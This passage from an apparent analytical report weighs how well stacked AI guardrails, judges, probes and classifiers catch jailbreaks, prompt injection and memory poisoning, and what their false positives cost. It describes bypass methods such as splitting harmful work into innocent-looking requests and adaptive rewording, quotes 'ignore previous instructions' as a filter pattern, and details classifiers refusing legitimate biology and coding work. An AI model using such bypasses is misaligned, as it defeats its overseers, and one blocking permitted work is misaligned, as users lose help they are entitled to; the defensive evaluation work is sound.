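Neither scoring method is correct for every team. Yang did not test human reviewers, so we don't know how many of the referred actions they would have stopped. If reviewers stop a share h of them, GPT-5.5 adds 13 + 8h catches in this example. That number approaches 21 with an attentive reviewer. It is 13 if the agent runs overnight and the program lets referred actions through when nobody answers. If the program holds them until morning, all eight are stopped, but so is any harmless work the judge referred. A vendor's catch rate is hard to use unless the vendor also states how it counted referred actions.

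### False positives combine differently

An attack succeeds only if every safeguard misses it, but any one safeguard can interrupt harmless work. A safeguard that evaluates actions in a new way therefore tends to catch more attacks and produce more false positives.

In two of Yang's three data sets, the rule layer flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. The DeepSeek judge also flagged 17, including six of the same ones, so together they flagged 28. Each of the other four judges had at most one false positive in common with the rule layer, so adding the rule layer to any one of them would have produced 16 or 17 more false positives, or nearly 7% of the harmless actions. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because one of the data sets deliberately included harmless actions that looked suspicious. Many of the flags may also have been warnings, which disrupt work less than blocks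 do.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang reports that the rules flagged 2.1% of the harmless actions in a data set that had helped to shape them, but 22.4% of those in the unfamiliar domain. The judges' rates varied between runs. Yang ran what was recorded as the same version of Sonnet twice, under different conditions, and it flagged six of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in the other. The overlap between the safeguards' misses hardly changed, so a team might be able to use Yang's finding about overlap, but it would have to measure its own false positives.

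How a stack combines its verdicts also affects the result. An early version of AgentTrust asked a judge about every action the rules had not blocked and took the more severe of the two verdicts. Its false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In a later version, the judge could override the rules only to make a verdict stricter, and only when it was confident. On 630 actions, this reduced misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false positives at 2.1%. The later version also used a stronger judge, so the confidence requirement may not explain all of the improvement.

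*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar order of authority, in which "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." This is sensible for a few irreversible commands, because a fixed rule blocks them however persuasive the excuse. It is riskier for a large, general set of rules, because the judge cannot correct their false positives. In the unfamiliar domain, Yang's combined system was correct about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. Yang concludes that the judge should have the main say there and the rules should be only advisory.

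### How far Yang's results apply

The rule layer had an advantage on most of the test data. The rules were tuned on one data set of 300 actions. While building another, of 630, Yang's project added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap and kept the case in the set. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these sets, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the unfamiliar domain. That domain had too few harmful actions to confirm on its own that rules and judges overlap less than two judges do.

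Yang then ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another research team. Every safeguard missed most of them. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another. But on a scale where 0 is full overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of rules and a judge scored only 0.43 to 0.49 under strict scoring, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main data. A team whose agent does unusual work should expect something closer to the lower figures until it has measured its own safeguards.

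Even on the main data, Yang did not establish that rules and judges miss actions independently. The study detected no correlation, but a correlation can easily go undetected in a small sample. Yang had set a test in advance for evidence of independence, and none of the four pairs passed it after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, with reviews counted as catches, the data were compatible with anything from a moderate negative association to a strong positive one. Multiplying their miss rates gives a reasonable first guess at how often both would miss similar actions, but relying on it would be unwise where a joint miss could be catastrophic.

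Finally, the study did not test attackers who adapt to the stack. People and language models wrote the test actions beforehand, and none of the actions changed in response to a refusal. A real attacker could, for example, word an action to mislead the judge. The estimate of about two layers therefore applies more to accidents and to attacks written without knowledge of the stack than to adaptive attackers.

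## What tests of guardrails show, and how they overstate protection

Vendors sell filters and classifiers for AI models as "guardrails" and usually advertise them with scores from a fixed test. A tester runs the guardrail on a set of harmful and harmless inputs and counts its mistakes. The 95% that the software team's vendor advertises is typical of such tests.

### Comparisons of commercial products

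In 2025, Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products of its own. The researchers turned every filter to its strictest setting and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. These are the results for the filters that check a prompt before the model reads it:

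| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platform 1 | 65 (52.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91.1%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92.7%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 2 stopped 47 more jailbreaks than Platform 1 and blocked only five more harmless prompts. Platform 3 stopped just two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 (1.6 percentage points), which could easily be chance, and blocked 125 more harmless prompts (12.5 points), most of them mathematics questions. At those rates, replacing Platform 2 with Platform 3 would stop one or two more of the 100 harmful actions in the software team's example and block about 1,240 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the figures no longer describe the platforms.

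Unit 42 also switched off the prompt filters and tested the filters that check the model's answers. These caught two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. The model refused many of the jailbreaks, so there were few harmful answers to catch. For the same reason, the prompt filters' scores overstate the harm they prevented. Some of the 112 jailbreaks that Platform 2 blocked would probably have failed without the filter.

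Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, tested four products on attacks against agents. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which makes the product that came first, DKnownAI Guard. It caught 96.5% of the harmful inputs and allowed 90.4% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard was second on harmful inputs with 95.3%, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails was second on harmless ones with 89.8%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety did less well on both. The test had only 166 harmless inputs, so DKnownAI Guard's lead over Amazon's product on those was a single input.

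The company also made choices that could affect the ranking. It relabeled the inputs itself and decided which outputs from each product counted as a block. For Azure, it counted any severity above zero, but for Lakera it counted only high-confidence results. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless inputs, so the comparison partly measures where the company set the thresholds. The creators of the source collections had labeled all the harmless inputs as harmful, which probably makes the false positive rates higher than they would be on ordinary work. No agent acted on the inputs, so the test could not show which would have led to damage.

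In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) likewise compared their employer's product with its rivals, and concluded that stronger security often makes a system less usable. A vendor's test can be sound, but a buyer should be wary of a small lead for the vendor's own product.

A guardrail's score also depends on where a developer puts it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. Meta's Llama Guard classifier had a false positive rate of 2.68% at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. A team that moves a guardrail to a different point in its agent can't assume the published rate still applies.

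### Tests with a safeguard switched on and off

A more useful experiment is to attack the same system with the safeguard off and then on. If the attack success rate is a without the safeguard and b with it, the safeguard's conditional catch rate is roughly 1 − b/a. This counts only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the model's own refusals no longer inflate the result.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that, across 580 scenarios, its own guardrail corrected 19.9% of the runs in which an agent had failed, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. For the stronger models, though, more than half of the failures occurred because the agent never made a required tool call. The 19.9% therefore largely reflects unfinished work and can't be used to estimate how many attacks the guardrail would stop.

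Anthropic has published results, with and without safeguards, for attacks on agents that use a web browser. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards stopped only about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped more than 80%. The older safeguards' small effect could be due to chance. They did somewhat better with Claude Sonnet 4, reducing attack success from 13.8% to 10.7%.

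Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, contain more of these comparisons. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in a similar test later that year. If the February test was the same size, the safeguards protected three scenarios.

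By September 2026, the model itself resisted nearly all such attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without probes, the safeguards that scan what an agent's tools return for planted instructions. An attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 graphical-interface scenarios. Without the probes, only two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, so the probes had almost nothing to catch. The counts were the same with the probes. Fable 5.1 has since had a successor, so a team should look for figures on the model it uses.

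Coding agents were much more vulnerable in the same report. The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker and trained it on the 40 test scenarios. It also built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of 200 attempts succeeds.

| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes on |
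|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped about 78% of each attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they protected only 13 of the 31 scenarios that the original attacker had broken, and two of the 38 that the stronger attacker had broken. The share of attempts stopped is the better measure of what the probes add if each attempt comes from a different person who tries once, but the number of broken scenarios matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

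The probes stopped about 80% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. A catch rate measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacks that get past Sonnet 5 are also hard for the probes to recognize.

Anthropic describes this as a deliberately permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task an agent is working on, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A team therefore can't infer from the number of broken scenarios how often real attacks would succeed.

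### When one safeguard interferes with another

The September report also describes a safeguard that made a different attack easier. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for attempts to use Fable 5.1 for hacking. When the classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

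With the stronger attacker, every successful attack again went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The classifier does not select requests at random, so the selection could explain some of the difference. Still, Anthropic attributes almost all of Fable 5.1's vulnerability in these tests to the switch. A test of the hacking classifier alone would miss this damage, which belongs in S, the term for side effects on other safeguards in the formula for marginal value.

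Anthropic's best result from comparing safeguards on and off came from browser agents. Attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios with no safeguards, and in none with both the probes and the judge that reviews the agent's actions. But Anthropic had created the attacks by testing an older model, so they were not adapted to these safeguards. Each scenario also had only ten attempts. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero out of 110 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The comparison also doesn't isolate what the judge adds, because Anthropic's product always runs the probes. A user who switches on the judge therefore starts with more protection than the "no safeguards" condition had.

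Most developers publish less than this. According to VentureBeat's comparison of documents available in spring 2026, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported tests in one setting using known attacks, Meta reported one benchmark, and Google reported no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Much of the public evidence comparing results with safeguards on and off therefore comes from one company's tests of its own systems.

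### The same guardrails around different models

A central question in *NRT-Bench*, the control-room benchmark, is whether a guardrail stack can help one model and harm another. Five agents running on the same model operate a simulated nuclear plant. An attacker sends them messages, sees some of the consequences and adjusts the next message. The attack succeeds if the simulator determines that the plant has lost a critical safety function, so no language model has to grade the result. The stack has ten layers, including a check on the sender's signature and a rule that two operators must agree to serious actions.

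Across four combinations of conditions, the full stack reduced average attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each average is based on about 287 sessions, so the increase for Haiku could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that the direction of the effect depends on the model, not the conditions, but the individual comparisons don't support this. Under one combination, the stack raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 23.6% to 29.2%, and under another it lowered Haiku's from 38.2% to 33.3%. The results suggest that the stack helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Haiku, but they don't establish that it made Haiku less safe.

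The safety advisor, an additional agent that runs on the same model as the operators and reviews their decisions, provides clearer evidence that a safeguard's value depends on the model. With the guardrails on and the plant in a normal state, adding the advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Haiku's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. That rise could be chance too, but in the logs Haiku's advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4-mini advisor rejected. A team that tested the advisor on GPT-5.4-mini and deployed it on Haiku would greatly overestimate its value.

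### Why fixed tests flatter a defense

The attacks in a fixed set usually come from attempts on some other system, so a defense can do well against them merely because it differs from that system. In *NRT-Bench*, when the attacker wrote fresh messages for each model, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time against Haiku and 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against both, the rates fell to 8.7% and 11.4%, so Haiku went from the weaker model to the slightly stronger one. The recorded set had a slightly different mix of conditions, which may explain part of the change.

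Fixed sets of test attacks also become outdated. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark. The test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

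Above all, fixed attacks don't adapt to the defense being tested. This is why the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* could score well against fixed attacks and then fail against adaptive ones. Anthropic cites that paper in warning that static benchmarks can create "a false sense of security", and its own results point the same way. The same Opus 5 model let through 2.68% of the original attacker's attempts and 90.93% of those by the stronger Gray Swan attacker.

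### Seven safeguards tested alone and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed built their experiment around adaptive attacks. They separate three questions that people often treat as one:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Do the safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker who targets the whole stack succeed?

Testing safeguards separately can give very different results from testing them together. Suppose an attacker beats two safeguards separately, using a different prompt for each, but each safeguard would have caught the prompt that beat the other. Both safeguards look weak alone, yet together they would stop both prompts. The attacker might still find a third prompt that beats the pair, and only an attack on the assembled stack can test for that.

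The researchers tested seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One safeguard is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize unsafe prompts and answers. Two probes read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A likelihood filter rejects text to which the model assigns very low probability, and a token-anomaly filter looks for unusual text. A refusal-priming prompt instructs the model in a way that makes it more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs each copy, and follows the majority if some answers refuse and others comply.

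The table shows results on Vicuna. The fixed attack adds the same text to every request. The search attack keeps revising a prompt until it gets past the safeguard being tested. In the rewriting attack, a language model reads the reply and rewords the request. The last column covers 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
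|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 32% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 32% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The likelihood filter stopped the fixed attack every time without causing any extra refusals, so anyone who ran only that attack would choose it. But it made no measurable difference against the search attack. Only the guard model had a large effect on the search attack, reducing its success rate from 74% to 3%. The perturbation aggregator had a small effect, and the other five safeguards had no detectable effect.

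The rewriting attack had about a thirtieth of the search attack's budget and succeeded less often overall. But it beat the guard model far more often, 19% of the time, because it made harmful requests look innocent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still withstood 81% of the attempts, but 78% also failed against the unprotected model, so the guard model added little or nothing against this attack. The refusal-priming prompt, useless against the search attack, reduced the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%. Each safeguard faced a separate run of the attack, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but this one is too large for that. Which safeguard adds the most depends on the attack the tester chooses.

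### What the unprotected model revealed

The row for no safeguard serves as both a baseline and a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search attack three times against the unprotected model and compared which requests the attack got answered. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. When they compared runs against different safeguards, none of the 21 pairs clearly exceeded that level. Without this control, a tester might have taken correlations of about 0.6 as evidence that the safeguards had the same weaknesses. The experiment could not show which safeguards were near-duplicates.

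The control also mattered when every safeguard screened the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because both missed every prompt, not because they blocked the same ones. The guard model blocked 786.

On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the model would have refused nearly all of those 514 anyway. The probe therefore hardly changed which attacks succeeded, even though a vendor could advertise a catch rate of 64%.

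### What the assembled stacks added

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combined safeguards, none of the four pairs they tried stopped more attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. For example, 66% of attacks got past the token-anomaly filter and the perturbation aggregator together, and 65% got past the aggregator alone.

A stack of the six safeguards other than the guard model did somewhat better. Attacks on it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. The attacker had gotten 47% of requests past every one of the six when each was tested separately, so the predicted success rate against the stack was 47%. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%.

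Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but luck could explain much of it. The search attack sometimes fails on a request that it would get answered on another run. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 they both succeed on only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of them. Counting only requests that fell in both runs would therefore credit two imaginary safeguards with seven points of protection. For three of the four pairs, the separate tests predicted 65% to 67%, about what this effect alone would produce. Whatever the explanation, combining the separate results made the stacks look safer than they were. The same happened on Llama-2, where the six-safeguard stack let through 6.3% of attacks instead of the predicted 1.3%.

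Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the full Vicuna stack, which included the guard model, and 3% of the time against the guard model alone. That difference could be due to chance. The guard model alone left 26 of the 100 harmless counterparts unanswered, while the full stack left 83 unanswered. For a team that already had the guard model, adding the other six safeguards would have stopped perhaps one more attack in 100 and turned away 57 more of the 100 harmless requests.

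Separate tests had predicted only 60 refusals, because many of the safeguards refused the same requests. The stack also refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The test involved no attacks, so luck in an attack cannot explain these extra refusals. Some safeguards change the prompt or instructions that the model receives, and the combined changes caused them. On another 400 harmless requests, from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the stack answered only two. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic, so refusal rates would probably be lower in normal use.

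### Errors in the grading

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether each attack had produced a harmful answer. When they submitted the same material twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. The model declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by seven to nine percentage points for every safeguard except the guard model.

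One author also labeled 618 answers, mostly ones that had been difficult to grade, without seeing the automated graders' verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks to their 402. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they make it hard to rank the six weaker safeguards. Many agent benchmarks also use a model to grade results, so differences of a few points in them deserve similar caution.

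The exact percentages should not be applied to modern agents, because both protected models are small and old, and the attacks were single chat prompts with no tools or planted instructions. But any test of a safeguard needs a control without the safeguard and more than one kind of attack.

### What a fixed-set score can still support

A fixed test is still an easy way to identify a safeguard that does nothing. If a general-purpose classifier misses most known attacks of the kind it is supposed to stop, there is little reason to expect it to stop attackers who improve on them. A high score is weaker evidence that a safeguard works, as the likelihood filter's perfect result against the fixed attack shows.

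Fixed tests are also reasonable for accidents and unsophisticated attacks, which don't adapt. A team can estimate the conditional catch rate from a recent collection of such cases, as long as it first removes the cases that its model and existing safeguards already handle. If the team runs two products on the same collection, it can also count how many of one product's misses the other catches.

False positive rates measured in tests predict real use better than catch rates do, since harmless users have no reason to search for inputs that a guardrail will block. But the test inputs have to resemble the team's own work. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark.

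A team can also rerun the same fixed set after each update to the model or a safeguard. A sudden fall in the score would show that the update had broken something, even if the score was never a good estimate of protection. For adaptive attackers, the team should treat the catch rate from a fixed set as an upper limit and use a lower value of c in the formula for marginal value.

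## What false positives, delay and lost usefulness cost

The software team's invented counts assumed that 1% of the agent's actions were harmful. Attacks on a real agent may be much rarer, and the rarer they are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each attack it catches. Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that such a detector is limited mainly by its ability to avoid false alarms, rather than its ability to recognize attacks.

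Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, such as web pages and emails, and one of them contains an injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones. That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, so any particular alarm has less than a 1% chance of being right. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − b) / (b·d)

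where b is the base rate, d is the detector's catch rate and f is its false positive rate. A perfect catch rate would only reduce the ratio from 105 to 100, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 10.5.

The ratio is worse for an additional safeguard, because the existing stack already stops most attacks. In the team's example, only 6% of attacks get past the stack but not the new classifier, which also blocks 1% of harmless actions that the stack would have allowed. If it performed the same way on these tool results, it would block about 1,670 harmless ones for each additional injection it stopped.

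Such a ratio alone doesn't justify rejecting a safeguard. If each false alarm causes a retry that costs five cents, 1,670 of them cost about $84, which is worth paying to prevent a $50,000 theft. If each one takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, they take about 278 hours in total.

### How false positives add up

If the safeguards in a stack make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks a harmless action is

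1 − ∏(1 − f)

where f is each safeguard's false positive rate and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the safeguards. Five safeguards that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block 4.9%.

Overlap reduces the total. If all five safeguards block the same harmless actions, the total stays at 1%. In the team's table, the existing stack blocks 50 of the 9,900 harmless actions and the new classifier blocks 119. Together they would block about 168 if their mistakes were independent, but they block 149 because both block the same 20 actions. Safeguards that change the prompt can instead raise the total. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-safeguard stack refused some requests that no safeguard had refused alone.

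The same formula applies to the steps of a task. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per action for its coding agent's judge. At that rate, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, in a 100-action task and about 87% in a 500-action task.

False positives within a task are probably not independent. For example, an agent testing a login system may take many actions that look suspicious. Suppose all the false positives occur in a tenth of the tasks, which raises the rate in those tasks to 4% per action. The average is still 0.4 wrong blocks per task, but only about 10% of tasks have any, compared with 33% under independence. The affected tasks get about four wrong blocks each.

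### Four memory defenses tested without attacks

*The Price of Safety* measures both kinds of accumulation. The study tested defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later treats as fact. It used five long conversations with no attacks, so everything a defense blocked was a false positive. It ran each defense three times, and each run had 750 conversational turns and 255 questions about them.

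Three of the defenses screen a turn before the agent stores anything from it. One looks for eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions." Another, a provenance check, blocks turns that did not come from the user. The third, an anomaly detector, uses a language model to check whether the turn is suspicious. The fourth defense, a reranker, runs when the agent answers a question. It uses a model to check whether each of the ten memories the agent retrieves should be trusted.

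The table compares each defense with an undefended agent. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token.

| Defense | Harmless material blocked | Change in correct answers, percentage points | Extra tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text patterns | 0% of turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0% of turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
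| Reranker | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defense detectably reduced accuracy, alone or in the stack. But the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are not good evidence of a benefit either. The anomaly detector blocked the same three turns in every run, and each block changed what the agent stored afterward. Differences in what the agent stored could change accuracy a lot even without any blocking. In one conversation, accuracy rose by nine points under the provenance check, which had blocked nothing.

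The provenance check's perfect record is also uninformative, because the conversations didn't include the source of each turn and the program treated every turn as the user's. In an agent that learns from web pages and files, the same check could block a lot of useful material.

A small error rate per memory can affect many questions. The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged. With ten memories per question, independent errors would have affected about 20% of questions, but because the errors clustered, they affected 14.9%. The reranker judged a memory each time the agent retrieved it, without seeing the question or the original conversation, and it dropped each rejected memory an average of 2.4 times.

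In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two contained anything that justified dropping them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but the undefended agent answered correctly and the defended one incorrectly in only three of those 26 cases. Accuracy alone would therefore not show how often the agent was missing relevant information, and missing information might matter more on harder questions.

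An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent with the reranker ran on a different model from the undefended agent, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. The remaining 1.5 points could have been due to chance. To measure a safeguard's downsides, a team has to keep the agent's model the same, unless switching models is part of what the safeguard does.

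### The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it knowingly accepted many false positives from the model's safeguards. These included classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Approved organizations could use the same underlying model with looser safeguards under the name Claude Mythos 5.

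Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave the cybersecurity classifiers a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, meaning that they block a wider range of probably harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic also published a list of what the classifiers should block, which includes writing ransomware and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The classifiers should allow debugging, analyzing logs and fixing known flaws, so blocking these is a mistake. Anthropic considers some activities in between, such as scanning public systems, low-risk but often blocks them on purpose. The number of false positives depends on whether these deliberate blocks are counted, but a user with a legitimate request loses the same thing either way.

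The classifiers initially blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons for accepting this. Misuse could be catastrophic, since the company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could substantially help someone developing a biological weapon. Building a more precise classifier first would also have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

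The argument about delay depends on the alternative to releasing Fable 5 with the broad classifier. If the alternative was no release, a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 lost nothing, because Fable 5 would not have been available anyway, and people in other fields gained a better model. But if Anthropic could have released Fable 5 with a narrower classifier, every unnecessary fallback denied a user the better model. Anthropic's argument is convincing for the launch if no adequate narrower classifier existed, but it became weaker once the company could build one.

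### How much usefulness the classifiers cost

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It is also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about biology or security.

For people who do, the loss was much greater. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

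Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding.

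The benefit of the new classifier is also hard to judge from its catch rate. Amazon's researchers had used the technique to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, blocking the technique denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. The classifier's main value may have been reassuring the government, which lifted the controls on June 30, or blocking related techniques that nobody had reported.

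In August, Anthropic revised the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulting experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results or learn about biology, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

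Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* reports that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to allow users to look for software vulnerabilities. A policy change can reduce blocks without making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, so the 60% figure overstates the technical improvement.

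Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 allows a more direct estimate of the remaining loss of usefulness. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, including some in computational biology and physics. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 55.8% of its attempts, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, succeeded in 60.9%. The difference of 5.1 points is about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score. Given the standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about ten points. The benchmark is weighted toward science, so the loss on ordinary software work is probably smaller.

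### What Anthropic published about misses

Narrowing a classifier can let more harmful requests through, and that risk has to be weighed against the reduction in false positives. For biology, Anthropic wrote that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research could help either medicine or weapons). Anthropic gave no miss rate for the old or the new classifier.

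Without those rates, it is unclear whether the 85% reduction includes additional misses. If the new classifier still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests were unnecessary, and the update was almost entirely beneficial. If it catches less, even a few additional misses could outweigh the benefit to many users, assuming losses are as large as Anthropic fears.

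In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on a set of harmful requests, but a perfect score leaves no room to show whether one version is better than another. A more informative test used an adaptive attacker that had 400 calls to the model and could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, so the reduction in false positives did not noticeably help this attacker.

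Outside testers at Trajectory Labs similarly spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards and never produced a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers succeeded by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. These tests make a large increase in misses unlikely for the tasks they covered, but they don't measure the miss rate in real traffic. They also don't measure the effect of allowing vulnerability searches, since Anthropic no longer counts those as misses.

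### Harmless text that resembles an attack

False positives are most common where harmless and harmful material look alike. *The Price of Safety* cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. With no attack present, an injection detector's false positives reduced the share of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise have done. GPT-4o is an old model, but the detector caused the loss, and a newer agent would also fail if a detector withheld information it needed.

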